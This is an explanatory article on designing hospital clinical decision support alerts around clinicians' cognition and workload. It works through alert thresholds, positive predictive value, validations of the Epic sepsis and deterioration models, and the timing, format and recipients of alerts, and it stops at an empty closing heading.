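# Designing clinical AI alerts, overrides and care pathways around how hospital clinicians decide

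## How hospital clinicians decide and where AI output enters

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice while they decide on care. In a hospital it mostly runs inside the electronic health record, where clinicians read results, write notes and place orders. It warns of unsafe prescriptions, flags patients who may be getting worse and, more recently, suggests diagnoses or comments on treatment plans. The field has no agreed list of what counts as decision support, according to AHRQ's *clinical practice improvement and redesign*, a paper from the US government's healthcare research agency. Most hospital systems, though, use fixed rules, machine-learning risk scores or language models. Whether patients benefit depends on the software's accuracy and on much else, starting with how clinicians think and work.

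### Rules, scores and language models

A fixed rule is a condition somebody has written in advance. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders a penicillin, the system shows a warning. Some rules only warn, and others block the order. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Rules can produce most of what the doctors described, such as warnings about allergies, doses and interacting drugs, reminders about preventing blood clots, and prompts to fill in a resuscitation plan. Anyone can read a rule and see why it fired. But a rule covers only what its writers included, so a warning about two interacting drugs will also appear for a patient who has taken both safely for ten years.

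Developers make a machine-learning risk score by fitting a model to the records of past patients. The model uses a current patient's recorded data, such as pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and age, to calculate a number, such as the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. An early warning score estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon deteriorate. Long before machine learning, nurses calculated these scores by adding up points for abnormal vital signs on a paper chart. A clinician who doubts a machine-learning score usually has no short rule to check it against, and the score alone doesn't indicate a diagnosis or a treatment.

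A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that reads and writes text. Given a patient's notes, it can list possible diagnoses, write a summary, or raise objections to a plan. Its errors can read as fluently as its correct sentences. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of AI in diagnosis, older instruments such as laboratory analysers supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas decision support supplies an interpretation that directly enters the clinician's deliberation.

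Any of these systems can reach a clinician through an alert, a message that software sends when a rule or model triggers it. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish these alerts from bedside monitor alarms because a monitor alarm starts from a sensor or a technical fault, and staff configure it and respond to it differently.

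### Recognition, analysis and memory

Psychologists usually describe diagnosis as a mixture of fast, largely unconscious pattern recognition and slow, deliberate reasoning, in which the clinician lists what could explain the findings and tests each explanation against them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds. Recognition also draws on remembered cases, since doctors in another experiment diagnosed a skin condition more accurately when they had just seen a similar one. Much of the knowledge used in recognition is stored as what researchers call illness scripts, compact mental descriptions that link who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what it looks like at the bedside. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating, restless patient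 after an operation may think of bleeding before counting the pulse. Checking whether the patient is bleeding, by comparing today's blood count with yesterday's and looking at the drains, takes slower, deliberate reasoning.

Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and attempts to train clinicians out of their biases have had inconsistent results. Sánchez therefore argues that the evidence does not support the view that fast thinking causes the errors and slow thinking prevents them. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, which reviews the same theory, also notes that fast judgements can be highly accurate on very little information. If haste were the whole problem, software that tells the doctor to stop and think might be enough. But if the doctor does not know that a drug can cause this rhythm disturbance, or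 cannot tell two likely diagnoses apart, the software has to supply the missing knowledge. Sánchez expects decision support to help most when it does this without adding mental load, but found no study that had directly tested whether it does.

Mental load matters because working memory, which holds information while people use it, is small. The usual estimate is about four chunks, where a chunk is any group of items that means something as a unit. An older estimate was seven items, and the limit varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, and one or two for shaded cubes. Without rehearsal, the contents fade in less than 30 seconds, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency. These are laboratory figures, and expertise lets people hold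 more information. "Septic shock" may be a single chunk for an experienced doctor but five separate observations for a student. Even so, having to remember three numbers from one page of a system to the next uses up most of a person's working memory.

### Many patients, many hands

Ward staff can rarely focus on one problem for long. For *How much time do nurses have for patients?* (2011), Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues shadowed 57 nurses on two wards of a Sydney hospital for 191 hours. The nurses completed 72 tasks an hour and changed task every 55 seconds on average. They were interrupted only about twice an hour, but 27% of the interruptions came during medication tasks, when a mistake can directly harm a patient. The observers worked on weekdays between 07:00 and 19:00, on wards that still used paper charts, so the figures may not apply to nights or to fully computerised wards. *Nurses'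 Work Interruptions and Responses* reports a range of 0.4 to 13.9 interruptions an hour across studies.

Doctors' work is interrupted in much the same way. *Struggling to fit the white coat and the role of contextual factors* includes field notes on a newly qualified doctor who began examining a patient with a headache at 10 pm. Her pager went off at 10.05, 10.12 and 10.16, each time about somebody else, and she finished at 10.25 with a longer list of jobs. Doctors also spend much of their time on the computer. In *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents*, observers followed 80 American doctors in their first year of training, who spent 10.3 hours of a 24-hour day on patients' records and 3.0 on direct patient care. An alert in the record will therefore often reach a doctor who is at the screen but already in the middle of a task.

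Different members of a hospital team know different things about a patient. A nurse may have noticed that he is sleepier than yesterday, and the surgeon may know that the operation was difficult, while the doctor on call has read about neither. To act together, they need what OSHwiki calls common ground, a degree of shared understanding within the team. Building it takes conversation, but Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses spent only about 3.7% of their time with doctors, roughly 19 minutes in an 8.5-hour shift. The share of time nurses spent working alone rose from 27.5% to 39.4% between the study's two rounds of observation.

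Clinicians are supposed to pass on this understanding at handover, when one shift transfers its patients to the next. *Hospital at night* describes a 2003 exercise in which British hospital staff monitored junior doctors' nights and found poor systematic handover and a workload that ranged from minimal to extremely busy, depending on grade and specialty. That evidence is more than twenty years old, but the staffing problem behind it is structural. Evenings, nights and weekends make up 75% of the year. *A survey-based cross-sectional study of doctors' expectations and experiences of non-technical skills* describes British hospitals where a skeleton staff of junior doctors, nurses and support workers provides most of the care in those hours, often across specialties, so an alert at night may well go to someone who has never met the patient.

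### Fitting the tool to the work

Cognitive ergonomics is the discipline of fitting tools and tasks to these limits of perception, attention, memory and reasoning. Most of its advice is simple: limit how many things a person must hold in mind, display information so that nobody has to remember it, and avoid forcing people to switch between tasks. A risk score, for example, could appear beside the last twelve hours of blood pressure readings. In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline*, Awad, Loveday and colleagues (2026) list alert fatigue, mental overload and a slower record system among the ways poor decision support can contribute to harm. The guideline they evaluated, written for public hospitals in New South Wales, has designers consider whether decision support is the right solution before they consider what it should look like. Users liked the guideline in a survey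 of 24 people and ten interviews, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to safer software.

A tool that suits one person at a quiet desk can still fail on a ward, so human-factors researchers, who study how people and systems interact, look at the whole setting. In healthcare they often use a model called SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety. The version in NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) divides a work system into six elements. For a deterioration alert, these would be the people (nurse, doctor and patient), their tasks, the record software and other tools, the noise and layout of the ward, the hospital's staffing and rules about who calls whom, and outside pressures such as regulation. The work system shapes the processes of care, which shape the outcomes. NHS England puts people at the centre of the model because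 it says design should support them, not replace or compensate for them. After an incident, investigators using SEIPS look for interactions between elements rather than a single cause.

One doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues gave an example of such an interaction. A prompt to update the resuscitation plan appears when a doctor opens the chart, and the doctor dismisses it because "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The prompt may be correct and the doctor careful, but the prompt doesn't fit the task the doctor opened the chart to do, and retraining the doctor would not change that. In the same interviews, Newton and colleagues found causes of alert fatigue in every part of the SEIPS work system. The model's breadth is also its limitation, because investigators can use it to list places to look but not to estimate which one matters most.

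### From data to outcome

*Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (Coiera, 2019) traces the value of a health information system through five steps: a person uses the system, they receive information, the information changes a decision, the decision alters care, and the patient's outcome changes. Each step happens only some of the time, so the chance of completing all five is the product of the chances of each step following from the one before. Examining the steps separately can help locate where the benefit is lost.

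Coiera's worked example comes from cardiac rehabilitation, where teams received periodic computer reports on the quality of their care. These reports work more slowly than bedside alerts, but the same calculation applies to both. Of 1,000 quality indicators, 614 showed a problem. The teams chose to act on 379 and completed the action for 31, and patients' outcomes did not measurably change. If the teams had chosen to act on all 614 problems and completed the same 8%, they would have completed about 50 actions, compared with about 190 if they had completed half of the 379. Coiera concludes that a better reporting tool would have made no difference, and that the teams needed staff time and leadership.

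Most of a model's advantage can also be lost earlier, before the doctor reaches an answer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The model alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors was well within what chance could produce.

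For hospital alerts, the chain needs more detailed steps: data, score, threshold, alert, judgement, acceptance or override, care, and outcome. The threshold is the risk score at or above which the software sends an alert, and an override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. A fixed rule uses no score, and a language model may have no threshold, but the later steps are the same for all these systems.

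In an invented case, the risk score of a patient on a surgical ward, two days after a bowel operation, crosses the threshold at 03:10. The patient's nurse is looking after six people. The one junior doctor covering this ward and several others is busy on another floor. The alert could fail to help this patient at any link.

| Link | How it can fail at 03:10 |
|---|---|
| Data | The nurse has counted the patient's breathing rate but not yet entered it, so the software is working from the evening's figure. |
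| Score | The model learned mostly from patients who had not had surgery, and misreads the ordinary after-effects of an operation. |
| Threshold | The hospital set the threshold so high that the patient had been deteriorating for hours before the score reached it. |
| Alert | The message goes to the record inbox of a doctor who is nowhere near a computer. |
| Judgement | After a night of irrelevant alerts the nurse barely reads this one (alert fatigue), or the doctor accepts the software's suggested cause without enough checking (automation bias). |
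| Acceptance or override | The doctor overrides the alert for a reason that was sound at midnight and no longer holds. |
| Care | Nurse and doctor agree that the patient needs urgent review, and nobody is free to come. |
| Outcome | The patient gets prompt treatment, but it comes too late to help or was never going to change the course of the illness. |

The links also affect one another, which limits the use of simple multiplication. If the hospital lowers its threshold to catch this patient at 01:00, the nurse will see more alerts about the other five patients and may read each alert less carefully. Coiera accepts that no known formula captures how earlier steps shape later ones, and so measures the value of each step separately instead of inferring it from the previous step.

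## How a risk score becomes a number of alerts

A risk score gives a hospital a number for every patient, updated many times a day, and the hospital has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. The number of alerts, and how many of them are for patients who have the illness, depend on the model, the threshold and, to a surprising degree, how common the illness is in that hospital.

### From 1,000 admissions to 181 alerts

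Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. But a nurse who has just received an alert wants to know how likely this patient is to be ill. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have, or will develop, the condition. A hospital can calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all its patients who have the condition.

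Take 1,000 admissions, 7% of whom develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Of the 70 patients with sepsis it flags 33%, or about 23, and misses 47. Of the 930 without sepsis it wrongly flags 17%, or about 158. Staff therefore get 181 alerts, 23 of them correct, and the positive predictive value is just under 13%. In general:

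positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Most of the alerts are false because there are so many patients without sepsis that the 17% of them who are flagged far outnumber the true cases. An alert raises a patient's estimated chance of sepsis from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 8. The absence of an alert changes the estimate even less, since 47 of the 819 unflagged patients, nearly 6%, also have sepsis. If only 2% of admissions had sepsis, the same model would find 7 cases and send 167 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 4%.

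### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

The percentages in the example are those of a real sepsis model. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and others at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and published the result in 2021. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list that study's figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*: 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and the positive predictive value was 12%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

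AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Researchers like AUROC because it requires no choice of threshold and does not depend on prevalence. For the same two reasons, it does not show how many alerts a ward will receive or how many will be false.

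Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently, which explains some of the gap between their figures. One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The model did little better at other hospitals, though. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of its first version and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

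In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions side by side on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

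| Health system (second version, 60% sensitivity) | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.92, compared with 0.85 in Oregon. But an alert in Oregon was more likely to be correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's.

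The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model gave a usable warning for roughly 42% of patients with sepsis.

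### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a patient has probability p of having the condition. If the software alerts, staff gain a benefit B when the patient does have it and pay a cost C when the patient does not. The average value of the alert is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of finding a case is nine times the burden of a false alert, the software should alert at any risk above 10%. If the benefit is nineteen times the burden, the threshold drops to 5%. Someone has to choose this ratio by weighing an earlier dose of antibiotics against a quarter of an hour of a nurse's time.

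The staff time taken by a false alert is the part of C that varies most. A false alert may lead to blood tests or unneeded antibiotics, and too many false alerts cause alert fatigue, but every one takes someone away from other work. This may do almost no harm on a quiet afternoon, but at three in the morning, when the nurse has six patients, it may delay another patient's pain relief or the discovery that he is bleeding. If C doubles while B stays at nine times the original value of C, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

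A team's capacity can determine the threshold by itself. If nurses can assess nine patients a day and the software flags twenty, the nurses will have to choose among the alerts by some rule of their own. The hospital could instead set the threshold so that about nine patients cross it. If the ninth-highest risk is 20%, working backwards through the formula shows that the hospital is treating the benefit of a true alert as only four times the harm of a false one. Managers who think the benefit is nineteen times the harm have an argument for hiring nurses, which they may need more than a better model. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation, which builds software for Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, plans to set the thresholds for its deterioration model at one hospital partly by how much work the response nurses can handle.

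The rule requires a true probability, but many commercial scores are not probabilities. A score of 60 from the second Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Before using the rule, the hospital has to find out what share of its own patients with each score later developed sepsis.

The rule is also easy to apply to the wrong patients. The positive predictive value is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, whereas lowering the threshold affects only the patients just beneath it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version in a silent trial, in which clinicians did not see the output, on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. At a threshold score of 9, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 11%. At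 a higher threshold, it flagged 60% of cases with a positive predictive value of 20%.

Per 1,000 encounters, the lower threshold gives about 24 cases found and 188 false alerts, and the higher one 18 cases and 70 false alerts. Using the lower threshold finds six or seven more patients but adds 118 false alerts, about 18 for each extra case. Only about 5% of the added alerts are correct, less than half the 11% average for all alerts at the lower threshold. They are worth sending only if the benefit of a true alert is at least 18 times the harm of a false one.

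Dutta and colleagues also used decision-curve analysis, which applies the same weighing to a whole population. The net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the number of false ones multiplied by C/B. In the example of 1,000 admissions, if B is nine times C, the 23 true alerts minus a ninth of the 158 false ones gives a net benefit equivalent to about five cases. If B is nineteen times C, the net benefit is about 15, but alerting on all 1,000 patients would give 21. At that ratio, a threshold that misses two-thirds of sepsis is much too high. For the second version, Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only where the harm of a false alert was small relative to the benefit of a true one. No threshold brought that version's positive predictive value above 50%.

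### Alerts about patients already under treatment

B is the benefit of an alert over what would have happened without it. If the doctor has already taken blood cultures and started antibiotics, B is close to zero, and the alert isn't worth the interruption even if the patient certainly has sepsis. The usual accuracy figures count such alerts as fully correct.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model depended on when its predictions were made. They scored the model in three ways on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the positive predictive value was 16%. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, these fell to 0.62 and 8%. When they counted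 only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or lactate (a blood test used to assess severe illness), the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. The positive predictive value was 5%, and the model flagged one in five of the patients who would develop sepsis.

The order of events explains most of this. In 85% of sepsis cases, a suspicious order came before the patient met the criteria. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Lack of data also accounts for some of the fall, since the record held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores and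 patient history, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than Epic's. Early sepsis is hard to predict from any data, and Epic's reliance on doctors' behaviour appears to have made it harder.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a company spokesperson responded that several organisations had studied the model in other workflows and published positive effects on patients' outcomes. That is possible even with an AUROC of 0.47, because an alert about a patient whom one doctor already suspects of having sepsis may still prompt the rest of the team to act sooner. But the hospital could not describe that benefit as prediction, because it would come from reminding the team.

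The second version does much better on this test. Measured against the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. For the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order. However, the alerts were live, so some doctors may have ordered cultures because of them. The study's definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so those orders could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The definition also excluded sepsis that nobody treated.

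The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoids the first problem. Using the same definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they discarded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they discarded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, but that seems too favorable given the drop. In Kamran's data, a lactate order was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, occurring in 47% of sepsis cases.

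Lead time is the time from an alert to the start of the illness, so it depends heavily on when the illness is considered to have begun. At the threshold score of 9, the model in the silent trial gave a median lead of 3.4 hours before patients met Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases and indicated when antibiotics should start. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Written cases are tidier than real ones, and these were different patients from those in Boston, but an alert three hours before the definition is met may still come several hours after a good clinician would have started antibiotics.

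### Scoring the same patient all day

The calculations so far have used one score per patient. But the second Epic model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week gets more than 600 scores, any of which could cross the threshold. Researchers usually check only whether each patient's highest score crossed it, while staff have to deal with each alert they receive.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did the calculation both ways for 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, using the second version without local retraining. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they checked, for every hour of each stay, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next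 eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The usual method makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. For patients who develop sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset, so false alerts earlier in their stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. The hourly method can make the model look worse than it is, because it counts a warning nine hours ahead as false even though a nurse might find it useful. Wong and colleagues found a large difference between time windows. Their four health systems would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time in the stay. The larger numbers apply to a team that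 must respond immediately, and the smaller ones to a team drawing up a watch list.

Hospitals limit repeated alerts with a suppression period after each alert, during which the software sends no more about the same patient. One example is the deterioration system that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation introduced in May 2025 for patients on units between the general ward and intensive care. Every 20 minutes, it takes new data from the record and estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the risk is above the threshold, it pages a nurse on the patient response team and then silences all alerts about that patient for six hours.

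Without the six-hour silence between pages, a patient who stayed above the threshold all day would generate 72 pages instead of four. At Duke University Hospital, the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays by mid-April 2026, nearly three per stay. Duke reports a rate of 8.7 pages a day, but its totals work out to about 12 a day since launch. The difference may be because Duke later lengthened the silence from four hours to six and excluded patients receiving comfort care, both at the nurses' request.

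Pausing alerts for six hours after each page can delay care for a patient who gets worse during the pause. For example, the system might page a nurse at 06:00, and she finds the patient stable. If he begins to bleed at 08:00, the software recalculates his risk at 08:20, 08:40 and 09:00 but sends nothing until noon. The pause also starts when the page is sent, so a nurse who misses it gets no reminder for six hours.

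Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the Epic model for eight hours after each alert, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who will develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the silence that follows blocks a well-timed one. The simulation probably overstates the harm on a real ward because it leaves out anything staff do after the first alert. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who receives a page examines the patient and keeps them on her rounding list for the next 24 hours. Silencing alerts is much safer after an examination like that than after a page nobody read. A hospital could also let a steep rise in the score break the silence, though this would add some pages.

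Suppression cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour suppression period at their four health systems, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the positive predictive value stayed low.

### Six scores on the same wards

Hospitals rarely see competing scores tested on the same patients. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are commercial AI scores. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its successor NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are an older type, points scores that a nurse can calculate on paper. The study counted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score as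 deterioration, and 4.6% of patients had such an event.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Patients alerted on, moderate threshold | Deteriorating patients flagged, moderate threshold | Median lead time, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 0 hours |
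| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 5 hours |

A missed patient counts as a lead time of zero hours. At its high threshold, the Rothman Index flagged fewer than half of the deteriorating patients, so its median lead time is zero.

The Epic index's AUROC was only slightly lower than NEWS2's (0.808 against 0.831), but at the high threshold it gave an hour's warning or less for half of all deteriorations, compared with six hours for NEWS2. At the moderate threshold, eCART flagged slightly more deteriorating patients than the Epic index while alerting on 47,710 fewer people. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to its use of trends, such as the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past day. These help it avoid alerts about patients whose readings are always abnormal.

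Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it, so its first place still needs to be confirmed by people with no financial interest in it. Their interest does not explain why a free points score beat the Epic index. In two of three earlier studies at other hospitals, however, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS under different definitions of deterioration. The index's AUROC at Yale was not unusually low. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of the index and got 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

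The Yale data also don't show how many of the flagged patients the ward staff were already worried about. Nobody has yet tested these six scores the way Kamran and colleagues tested the sepsis model, so even eCART's 11-hour figure may include many patients whose nurses had already called for help.

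## When, how and to whom an alert appears

After setting a threshold, a hospital still has to choose when the alert appears, who sees it and what that person can do in response. Designers often start from a checklist called the five rights of clinical decision support: the right information, person, format, channel and time. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing and a doctor is ordering an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. Designers following the checklist might show a lower suggested dose (information) to the doctor (person) as a line on the order form (format) in the electronic health record (channel) while the doctor is choosing the dose (time).

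The checklist doesn't explain how to work out which person or format is right. Awad and colleagues add that it offers little help in deciding whether decision support is the best solution to a problem, or in evaluating it afterwards. Most of the evidence on the individual choices comes from drug warnings and preventive-care reminders rather than from machine-learning risk scores.

### The moment and the interruption

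Reminders often appear when a clinician opens a patient's chart. Software can detect this easily, but the clinician may not have time for the reminder at that moment. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed reported more alert fatigue on after-hours shifts, and also at the very start of a shift, when they didn't yet know enough about their patients to respond properly.

Drug warnings usually appear while a doctor is entering the order. By then someone has already chosen the drug, and it may not be the doctor entering it. One junior doctor explained clicking through warnings by saying "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". The senior doctor who chose the drug may have done so at the bedside, and will never see the warning.

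An interruptive alert stops the current task until the clinician responds, and the clinician has to remember what the task was and how far it had got. Working memory is limited, so a doctor who is working out a dose from the patient's weight, kidney function and last drug level has little room for a warning about something else. Responding can take several steps, as when one doctor had to cancel the order, open the patient's allergy list and work out what the entries meant after an allergy warning. Another doctor, already holding six pieces of information in mind, expected to forget two of them.

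Those are doctors' recollections, and the researchers did not time the tasks or check the orders for mistakes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites human-factors research from other settings in which false alarms made people respond less to alarms and could also worsen their work on the interrupted task.

Software could reduce how much the doctor has to remember, for example by letting them close an alert and reopen it later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts and found one system with this feature.

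A passive display is a score, icon or colour that is visible in the record but requires no response. It doesn't interrupt the doctor's train of thought, but many doctors will not notice it. One of the Australian doctors described alerts as "just part of the furniture". At the clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a passive alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested depression. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, found that the median doctor responded to 35% of these alerts. A quarter of the doctors responded to 7% or fewer, and another quarter to 72% or more, so the display's effect depended heavily on which doctor the patient saw.

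Clinicians seem willing to accept interruption when the danger justifies it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, some of whom wanted more prominent alerts for more serious risks. This fits the threshold rule, p > C / (B + C). An interruptive alert has a higher cost C than a passive one, so it needs a larger benefit B or a higher probability p. A hospital could reasonably show the same risk score passively at 10% and interrupt clinicians only at 30%. Awad and colleagues' guideline similarly uses the size of the risk to choose between a passive and an interruptive alert, and one of its users singled out that step.

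### Recipient, wording and action

Sending an alert to more people can make it less likely that anyone acts. The Australian doctors gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team because, as one put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". They were more tolerant of alerts about work they were personally responsible for, such as discharge medications, even when they often disregarded those alerts.

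The recipient's profession also matters, but the measured difference is small in absolute terms. In Ancker and colleagues' study of community clinics, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, after adjustment for how ill their patients were. But they accepted only 0.9% of the warnings, compared with 0.2% for doctors. Sending the doctors' warnings to nurse practitioners instead would have left more than 99% of them without effect.

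The Australian doctors wanted short alerts. One paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, which take around three seconds to read. Allergy and interaction warnings took longer to tell apart when they looked alike. Colour and typeface helped at first, but the same doctor said people stop noticing any format after seeing it 20 times in a day. Some also judged an alert's importance by its buttons, reasoning that a truly serious alert would not have a "not now" option.

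The evidence in an alert should let the reader judge quickly whether it applies to this patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined a year of allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a different drug in the same class or a related group. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug before. An alert that read "morphine: itching, 2014; has had codeine three times since" would give the doctor most of the information needed to decide, though it would not show whether the patient tolerated those three doses.

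An alert can also offer an action, such as a button that reduces the dose from 50 mg to 25 mg, so the doctor doesn't have to cancel the order and start again. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts that suggest a diagnosis as well as questioning a drug. The prospective outpatient study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the suggestion from that of an ordinary alert. Some of the researchers work for AESOP Technology, a company in Taipei.

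Hussain and colleagues found no sign that action buttons, or making prescribers give a reason for an override, raised acceptance. Part of the difficulty is that researchers measure acceptance differently. Some count clicks on an alert's "accept" button, while others search the chart for a later change to the order. In one study that did both, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by later changes. Counting clicks misses doctors who close the alert and then lower the dose, while counting later changes includes doctors who would have lowered it anyway. An action button lets doctors make some of those changes within the alert, which raises the click count even if prescribing stays the same.

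### Two explanations for alert fatigue

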